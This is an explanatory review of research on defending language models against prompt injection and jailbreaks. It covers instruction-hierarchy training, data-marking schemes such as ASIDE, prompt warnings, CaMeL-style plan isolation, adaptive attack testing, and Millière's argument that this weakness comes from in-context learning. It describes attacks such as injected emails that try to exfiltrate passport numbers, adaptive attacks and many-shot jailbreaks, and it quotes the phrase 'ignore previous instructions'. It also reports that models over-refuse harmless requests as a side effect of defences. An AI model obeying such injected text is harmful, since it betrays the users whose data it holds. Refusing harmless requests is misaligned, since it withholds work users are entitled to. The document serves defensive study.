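*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed training models to prioritize the developer's system message over the user's messages, and the user's messages over text from tools. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but it should not become a gardening assistant.

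To teach a model to combine compatible instructions, "The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) splits a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, places the parts at different ranks, and trains the model to respond as it would to the whole request. When instructions conflict, the model is trained to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent, or to refuse if it cannot proceed otherwise.

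They compared two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo with similar further training, only one of which was trained on these examples. That copy resisted attacks better on all the main tests, by up to 63%, and did about as well on tests of general ability. It also resisted jailbreaks better, although the examples included no jailbreaks. However, it refused more harmless requests on two tests designed to detect such refusals, one of which used requests that resemble jailbreaks.

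OpenAI later added a developer rank between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let $\mathcal{B}_{i-1}$ be the set of answers that the higher-ranked sources allow, and let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the set that satisfies the next source's instructions:

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if at least one answer is in both sets} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

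Suppose the developer requires the model to answer in English. If the user asks for fewer than 50 words, the model can follow both instructions by giving a short English answer. If the user asks for French, the instructions conflict, and the developer's takes priority.

This rule resolves conflicts between instructions, but an injected instruction need not conflict with any other. If the web page about tomatoes contains an instruction to write the summary in verse, the model can follow it and still give the user a summary, so the rule would allow it. To prevent this, the model must also learn that a web page has no authority to give instructions. Wallace and colleagues trained their model never to follow instructions it found while browsing or using tools, and listed this as something to refine. Taken literally, that training rule would also stop an agent from following a manual when the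 user asks it to.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. During training, a second model repeatedly revised its attacks against the current version, and reinforcement learning rewarded answers that obeyed the higher-ranked instruction.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
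| Resistance on OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance on CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 83% | 83% |
| Answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| Score for matching users' preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The last two rows suggest that performance in ordinary conversation fell modestly. The training data included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has said is not confidential. Without these examples, average resistance was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the score on tests for unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A model can therefore appear safer partly because it has learned to refuse too much.

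### Do models keep to the ranking?

Many models ignore the ranking of system messages above user messages even when nobody is trying to trick them. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on simple conflicts, such as a system message asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. The models followed such instructions 75–91% of the time when there was no conflict, but when there was one, they followed only the system's instruction in 10–46% of answers on average. GPT-4o did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

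Newer models are better at choosing which text to follow, but less so when the text comes from tools. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations. On average, they kept to the system's requirements 84.6% of the time when a user's request conflicted with them, and kept to the user's task 69.6% of the time when instructions in tool results conflicted with it. The rate for tool results ranged from 5.4% for Qwen 3 235B to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 also resisted attacks in chat better than attacks through tools.

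Resistance also varied with the kind of instruction. When a tool result contained an instruction to change the language or format of an answer, models resisted only 49.8% of the time, compared with 80.3% when the instruction was to disclose information. Models may have learned to recognise dangerous requests better than they have learned who is entitled to make requests.

Some apparent respect for rank may really be an effect of position. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied position, role and label separately in 14 open models. When two lines in one message conflicted, the first won 72–95% of the time, depending on the model. When the lines were in separate messages, the first won 23–63% of the time. A system message normally comes first, so a test that never moves it cannot tell whether the model is responding to its rank or its place. (Ye and colleagues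 found a similar effect of position on models' internal signal for the system role.)

A model can also represent a conflict between instructions internally without resolving it as its developer intended. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user over the system message, and that its choice was predictable from its intermediate vectors. Changing the vectors along the predictive directions raised obedience to the system message from 13% to 53%. This is evidence that those directions causally affect which instruction the model follows, although it covers only one model and four conflicts over format and style.

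Real agents may need more priority levels than current training provides. A coding agent, for example, may read instructions from a company, a project, a folder and several tools. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled instructions with up to 12 priority levels and told the model which labels took precedence. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks. The scoring was strict, since breaking one instruction meant failing the whole task, but none of the prompts was an attack.

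Accuracy on coding tasks fell as the researchers added levels and conflicts, even though the number of instructions stayed the same. GPT-5.4's score on these tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% with high reasoning effort. However, slightly changing the priority numbers without changing their order switched its result between pass and fail on 16.4% of the tasks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes training on five levels and penalising violations more heavily at higher levels.

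### Marking data inside the network

A model that has to work out from context which tokens are data can get this wrong, so some designs have the application mark the data. *StruQ* (2024) introduces structured queries, in which a front-end program puts instructions and data in separate, specially marked parts of the input. The researchers train the model to follow the instructions in the instruction part and ignore any in the data. They report better security with little loss of usefulness, though the method protected less well against attacks optimised by an algorithm than against attacks written by people.

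In StruQ, a word still enters the network as the same list of numbers, called its embedding, whether it is in the instructions or the data. *ASIDE* changes this by rotating the embedding of every data token. It divides the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

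If a token's embedding normally begins with 3 and 1, it begins with −1 and 3 when the token is in a document. The rotation adds no weights to the model and preserves the relations among data tokens, so the document's content remains available to the model. Text in the document cannot undo the rotation, because the application decides which tokens are data.

To test the design, the researchers fine-tuned several pre-trained models with and without the rotation, using the same 51,800 ordinary instruction examples, none of which was an attack. The versions without the rotation had special markers around the data and a prompt explaining the markers. The rotation raised Zverev and colleagues' separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model.

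| Injection test | Attack success without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks of a familiar type | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attacks of an unfamiliar type | 45% | 36% |

These are averages, and on a few tests individual models did slightly worse with the rotation. Usefulness hardly changed, except that Mistral 7B followed fewer instructions on one of two measures.

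In a further experiment, the researchers changed only the embeddings of a planted instruction, from those used for data to those used for instructions, and the model followed it almost twice as often. The rotation therefore affects whether the model follows text. But more than a third of the unfamiliar attacks in the last row still succeeded, so a model can have a clear signal that text is data and still follow it.

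ASIDE also requires the application to identify in advance which text is data. That is easy for an email program that only summarises messages, but harder for a general assistant whose user pastes in a recipe and asks it to adapt one step and follow another. The researchers tested only single exchanges, on models with 7 to 13 billion weights.

### Using the prompt as a defence

In-context learning can also serve as a defence, since a developer can put warnings and examples of good behaviour in the prompt. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that their position mattered a great deal. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash read an email containing an instruction to send the user's passport number to an attacker:

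| Defensive text | Position | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 98.4% |
| Description of prompt injection | Before the email | 98.2% |
| Description, one good response and one bad | Before the email | 89.6% |
| Description, four good responses and four bad | Before the email | 91.6% |
| Description of prompt injection | After the email | 63.4% |
| One good response | After the email | 19.8% |

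Putting one example after the email gave the model much better protection than putting eight before it. Chen and colleagues similarly stopped most jailbreaks that used many examples by adding a single refusal at the end of the prompt. But experiments by Laddha and colleagues show that models do not always follow the later text.

Putting defensive text after the email, the better position, also made summaries of harmless emails worse. Their quality score fell from 0.29 to 0.20 and then 0.12. The score hardly changed when examples came before the email.

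Shi and colleagues then tested defences on Gemini 2.0, using an automatic attack that repeatedly revises its own text. They first developed the attack against the undefended model, where it succeeded every time, and then let it adapt to each defence. The setting was a calendar tool:

| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Examples before the untrusted text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
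| Markers throughout the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.2% |
| Another model rewrites the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning after the untrusted text | 1.2% | 10.8% |

The warning worked best of these, but because it told the model not to reveal private information, it could also stop an assistant from sending a passport number to a travel agent when the user wanted it to.

Warnings in the system message help some models much more than others. In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, a detailed warning about tool results raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20's resistance rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B's stayed at about 5%.

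### Training on attacks, compared with a warning

To make the training examples for Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues took prompts containing attacks that had worked, added their warning, and kept the answers in which the attack now failed. Training on these examples therefore taught the model to continue with the user's task even without the warning.

Attack success rates were on average 47 percentage points lower than for Gemini 2.0 across three kinds of attack and two tools. With the calendar tool, which the training had left out, the success rate of attacks made of random-looking tokens fell from 98.6% to zero. The attack that revises its own text still succeeded 94.6% of the time. Adding the warning cut that to 6.2%, slightly below the 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone.

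A few lines of text in the right place protected against this attack far better than the training did. But the training reduced several kinds of attack without forbidding the user to share private information. Gemini 2.5 also ranked alongside other leading models on a public leaderboard, so any loss of general ability was probably small. However, Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in other ways, so only a comparison with a copy of 2.5 trained without the attacks could have shown how much the training itself reduced the attacks' success or the model's general ability.

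Adding one defence to another does not always increase protection. Guo and colleagues found that reminders in the prompt and checks by a second model helped the original GPT-5-Mini. After the model had received the ranked-source training, the same measures added little protection against fixed attacks, reduced its general ability more than they had before, and sometimes made it less resistant.

### Limiting what an agent can do

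Even a misled model can do little harm if it cannot act on what it has read. One way to achieve this is to choose the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two models, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. For the page about tomatoes, the plan might look like this:

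```
page = read_page(address)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this page", page)
show_to_user(summary)
```

The plan has no step for sending email, and text on the page cannot add one. An ordinary program carries out the plan and records where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call, it checks this record against a set of rules. If a plan does include sending an email and the recipient's address came from a web page, the program can block the message.

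This check differs from another defence that Shi and colleagues tested, which has a separate model judge whether an action is plausible given the user's request, without seeing the untrusted text. That defence held the adapted attack to a 3.0% success rate. But if the user asks an assistant to forward work emails, forwarding them to an attacker may look plausible to the separate model, whereas a record of where the address came from could reveal the problem.

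On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all injections while completing a comparable share of ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents working together. If an injection in a database reaches one agent and then another through tool results, both treat it as data, so it cannot change either agent's plan. The paper predicts that the loss in usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

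Better planning cannot remove this limitation entirely, because some tasks require the agent to choose its next steps based on what it reads. An agent with a fixed plan cannot carry out a request such as "do whatever this email asks" or "follow the installation guide on this website" if the steps are unknown in advance. The plan can include branches, for example one for emails that contain an invoice, but the privileged model has to write them before the agent reads the text. A developer could let the agent revise its plan after reading, but injected instructions could then change the plan. The developer could instead have the user approve each new step, which would give the user more to check.

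The protection also covers only actions, not the content of an answer, so the quarantined model could still write its summary in verse or repeat a false claim about tomatoes. Restrictions on actions therefore work best alongside a model that is itself hard to mislead, a combination Shi and colleagues also recommend.

### How to test a defence

Defences that looked strong in their developers' reports have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. A test should therefore let the attacker know the defence and revise the attack to beat it. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against three attack methods and found that the adapted attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of 24 combinations. The fixed attack did better in the other eight combinations, so a test needs both kinds of attack.

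Testing a model only against fixed attacks can make it look much safer than it is. A set of 1,799 prompts developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The 94.6% failure rate with the calendar tool appeared only in later tests with adaptive attacks.

People should attack the system too, and have a reason to keep trying. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 people, let them refine their attacks and usually offered a shared bounty of $510 for each combination of model and task type:

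| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| After ranked-source training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a second model checking answers | 43 | 7.1% |

The training helped even though the attackers made more attempts per task. But when Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack the improved one, the attacker's success rate kept rising. The checker slowed that attacker down, although it had added little against fixed attacks. So a perfect score on a fixed test, like the 100% on OpenAI's internal one, is not evidence that a model is immune to attack.

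The comparison should use the same model with and without the defence, and include tools and kinds of attack that the training did not cover. It should also measure how well the model does ordinary work on the same documents, because a model that refuses everything will resist every injection, which is why McCauley and colleagues ran separate tests without conflicts. For the email about the meeting, a good test would check that the assistant reports the new time, leaves the agenda alone when the user wants only a summary, and sends the agenda to Sam when the user asks it to do what the email says.

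## Is the exposure inseparable from the ability?

Language models are vulnerable to harmful prompts because they learn from prompts, according to the philosopher Raphaël Millière in *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023). By "alignment" he means making a model's behaviour fit chosen norms. His argument has five premises:

1. In-context learning works like a temporary fine-tuning of the model.
2. A small amount of harmful fine-tuning undoes safety training.
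3. Safety training makes harmful abilities less likely to appear but does not erase them.
4. A harmful prompt can therefore restore what safety training suppressed.
5. Blocking this effect would also block the learning that makes models useful.

He concludes that alignment is inherently hard to achieve without a severe loss of capability. Most of his examples are jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, but he expects agents that read planted instructions to have the same weakness.

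### Does a prompt work like fine-tuning?

Millière bases the first premise on the gradient-descent account of in-context learning, and acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from toy models. Some researchers also compared prompting with fine-tuning in real language models and found similar effects. But *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) reports that untrained networks, which cannot learn in context, had similarity scores about as high. Such scores are therefore weak evidence for the premise.

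Information also flows differently in fine-tuning and prompting. In fine-tuning, an error at the output changes every layer, including the first. When a model reads a prompt, each layer receives only the results of the layers before it. A version of gradient descent that followed this order resembled prompting much more closely.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends Dherin and colleagues' exact equivalence between context and weight changes to the Llama and Gemma architectures. But the weight changes still differ for each token, so the equivalence alone does not show that a harmful prompt would have the same effect as harmful fine-tuning.

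In the simplest networks, the same calculation does produce both the learning and the exposure. One gradient step of size 0.2 on the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) gives the answer 6 for the query 3. An attacker who wants the answer 30 only has to change the second example to (2, 24):

$$0.2 \times \big[(3 \times 1) \times 2 + (3 \times 2) \times 24\big] = 30$$

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved that an attacker can force a one-layer linear transformer to give any answer by replacing a single example. They could also steer larger transformers built like GPT-2, but attacks designed for a single gradient step made those models' answers wrong without producing the number the attacker wanted. The larger models therefore probably use a different procedure.

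Attacks also transferred poorly between the larger networks, even between those that differed only in their random starting point and were about equally accurate on ordinary problems. Networks can therefore learn about equally well from examples but have different weaknesses, although none of these networks was robust without special training.

### What safety training leaves in place

The second premise has better support. Millière cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmful questions and answers made a model give harmful answers in more than 99% of tests. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the data contain nothing obviously harmful. The examples responsible included failed tool calls and arithmetic problems told as stories, and the paper describes a way to find such examples so that developers can remove them before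 training. Developers have less control over what users and web pages add to a prompt.

The third premise fits what Arora and colleagues inferred from learning curves, but it applies only to training that comes after a model has acquired the harmful ability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead proposes filtering the pre-training data so that the model never acquires certain dangerous knowledge. However, someone could still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, and filtering would not prevent harms that require no special knowledge, such as insulting people.

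Experiments with many harmful examples support the fourth premise directly, so it does not depend on the comparison with fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also observed the change inside two models by putting 1 to 16 harmful examples before the same harmful question and recording the intermediate vector at the end of the prompt. As the number of examples rose, the vector moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. They explain the change in terms of fine-tuning, but this explanation is an approximation that assumes the examples have a small effect.

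Many jailbreaks use instructions or role-play instead of examples. To explain these as well, Millière suggests that certain words may make the model adopt a new internal objective, perhaps by calling up a kind of speaker it learned about in pre-training. He presents this as a hypothesis, and it is the least tested part of his argument.

### Does stopping the harm stop the learning?

Experiments can test the fifth premise by measuring how much a defence impairs the model's ability to learn from the prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery tried two kinds of defence on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with opposite results. First they added vectors to the model's intermediate calculations to help it distinguish the user's text from its own. Weak versions did not stop the attack, and strong ones disrupted both the attack and ordinary learning from the prompt, as Millière would predict.

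Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning stopped nearly all the attacks without weakening in-context learning on their test. Half of the attacks in the training data used imitation role tags, and they believe the protection would not have extended beyond the training examples without the tags.

Anwar and colleagues found a similar result in regression. They trained transformers on prompts in which an attacker altered up to three of the 40 examples, and the transformers became more resistant even to attacks that altered seven. Training against altered inputs hardly reduced ordinary accuracy, but training against altered answers reduced it moderately.

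These results refute the strongest version of the premise, that any defence must destroy useful learning. They don't show that every application could be defended with little loss of useful learning. For example, a company that moderates an online forum might put hateful posts in a prompt to show a model what to remove. The model has to learn from these posts without imitating them, so a defence that made it ignore all hateful text would leave it unable to do the task.

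### Conflicts between norms

Millière has a second explanation for jailbreaks. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims can conflict. If someone who claims to be a nurse asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, a full answer could help a nurse or enable a poisoning. An attacker can word a request so that refusing it seems unhelpful or unkind, and so rely on behaviour that post-training taught.

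In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), Millière treats this as the main explanation. He compares jailbreaks with social engineering, in which a criminal tricks an employee into breaking a security rule, for example by posing as a colleague with an urgent deadline. People sometimes fall for this, especially when they are rushed or overworked, but they can also stop and consider which duty matters more in the circumstances. Millière argues that ordinary safety training gives a model no comparable ability, so the wording of the request determines which trained tendency prevails.

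This explanation is less pessimistic than the first, because better training could correct the fault without reducing what a model learns from its prompt. Millière sees promise in OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. In the company's 2024 model o1, the method reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. But o1 still failed against 28% of attacks in a test of the most effective jailbreaks, and other early reasoning models sometimes gave a harmful answer even after mentioning the danger in their reasoning.

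Conflicting norms explain fewer prompt injections. A web page's request for a summary in verse, for example, does not set helpfulness against harmlessness.

### Three separate claims

The argument that exposure and ability are inseparable can mean three different things:

- Useful learning and harmful learning share a mechanism.
- Every defence costs some usefulness.
- No adequate defence exists.

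The first claim does not imply the third. In experiments by Anwar and colleagues, the same network could learn from both true and false examples, yet training made it much harder to mislead. Millière needs his fifth premise, that weakening the harmful effect weakens useful learning to an unacceptable degree, to conclude from a shared mechanism that no adequate defence exists.

The second claim does not imply the third either. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that a defence can have an unavoidable drawback and still be the best possible. Kumano studies a simplified transformer that learns from unaltered examples and then classifies a new input that an attacker has shifted slightly. If the transformer has enough layers and is trained on such attacks, its accuracy under attack approaches the highest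 that any classifier could achieve. But it is less accurate on unaltered inputs than a normally trained network, even with unlimited data.

A small example shows where the cost comes from. Suppose that inputs have two independent features that vary in a bell curve. In one class, feature A averages 2 with a variance of 4, and feature B averages 0.2 with a variance of 0.04. In the other class, the averages are −2 and −0.2. The two features are equally informative, because each average is one standard deviation from zero. The best classifier gives feature *i* this weight:

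$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average in the first class and $\lambda_i$ is its variance. The number $\tau$ is zero when there is no attacker and grows with the distance by which an attacker can shift the input. With no attacker, the weights are 0.5 for A and 5 for B. If the attacker can shift the input by a total distance of 0.44, $\tau$ is 1 and the weights become 0.4 and 0.19. The classifier now almost ignores B, because such a small shift can reverse it:

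| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best when there is no attacker | 92% | 44% |
| Best against this attacker | 85% | 79% |

The second classifier is seven percentage points less accurate on ordinary input and 35 points more accurate under attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do.

The size of the trade-off varied in Kumano's experiments with photographs. On one collection, the training lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6% and raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4%. On another, ordinary accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%, while accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, hardly better than guessing between two classes. These attacks altered pixel values, so the results are weak evidence of how much ability a model would lose by resisting written instructions.

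### Learning from a letter without obeying it

People often learn from text without doing what it asks. Suppose a stranger writes, "The bridge is closed. Please send me £500." The reader can learn that the bridge is closed and that the stranger wants money without sending any.

The Bayesian account allows the same distinction. A letter can be strong evidence about the bridge without being evidence about what the reader should do. If a planted instruction is equally likely to appear whatever the user wants, it does not change the odds of each possible task, however much the model learns from the rest of the page. A model can therefore learn from its context without obeying every source in it. ASIDE and the training on ranked sources have moved models in this direction, though neither works perfectly.

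*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash in the drawer. The worker understands the whole sentence but only takes the order. Schneier and Raghavan regard models' overconfidence and eagerness to please as choices made in training. But they think resistance to prompt injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science", according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

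An attacker can respond by imitating a source the reader trusts. Criminals do this to people with forged emails, and Ye and colleagues found that a model can internally represent text in a user's style as the user's even when the text is tagged as coming from elsewhere. An employee who suspects a forgery can phone the supposed sender, but a model can make such a check only if its developer has given it the means. Knowing the source also helps less against a jailbreak, because the attacker is the user.

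False information is harder to separate from useful learning than unwanted instructions are. If a true letter and a false one about a bridge give exactly the same evidence, no reader can tell which is true without further evidence, such as a look at the bridge.

### Safeguards outside the model

Even if a model remains easy to mislead, the system around it can limit the damage. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as the first of seven stages in an attack. After gaining access, the attacker may obtain more permissions, explore the system, stay in it, control it remotely and spread to other systems before carrying out the attack's goal. Defenders can interrupt the attack at any stage it depends on.

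For example, suppose an injection succeeds 5% of the time, then has a 10% chance of gaining the permissions it needs and a 10% chance of getting data past a filter:

$$0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.0005$$

The whole attack then succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, although the model fails once in 20. This assumes that the attack's chances at the later steps do not depend on how the injection succeeded, but a skilled attacker might look for a method that defeats several safeguards at once.

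External safeguards can make a system safer without making the model inside it better aligned, so they do not address Millière's question. They also help less when the answer itself is harmful, such as dangerous advice to a user, because a filter has to judge the text and may make some of the same mistakes as the model.

### Small risks and many attempts

A risk can be acceptable without being zero. Millière replies that even an attack with a tiny chance of success will almost certainly work if the attacker can keep trying, and compares this with guessing passwords. To keep the chance of any success below 1% over 10,000 independent attempts, a defence must fail less than about once in a million attempts:

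$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

Few measured defences come close to that. But a weaker defence can be enough if attempts are limited. A random six-digit code has only a million possibilities, so anyone with unlimited guesses will find it. A bank can still rely on such a code if it blocks the card after three wrong guesses, which leaves a thief a three-in-a-million chance. A company that runs a model on its own servers can similarly limit attempts and suspend accounts that keep attacking the model, though an attacker may open new ones.

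This protection disappears when a developer releases a model's weights, because an attacker can then practise attacks in private as often as they like. It also helps little when one success does lasting harm, such as when someone obtains instructions for a weapon, which they can keep and share.
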